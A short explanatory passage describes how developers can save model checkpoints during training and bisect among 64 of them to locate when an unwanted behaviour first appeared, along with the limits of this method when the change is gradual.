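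Developers can make later investigations easier by saving copies of a model throughout training and recording the data used between them. If the first of 64 copies behaves well and the last does not, an investigator can test one near the middle, discard the half where nothing changed, and repeat. Six rounds are enough to find two neighbouring copies between which the behaviour appeared, which leaves much less data to examine. This works only if the behaviour appeared fairly suddenly and then persisted. If it built up gradually, testing all 64 copies would show when it grew fastest, but there might be no single change to find.
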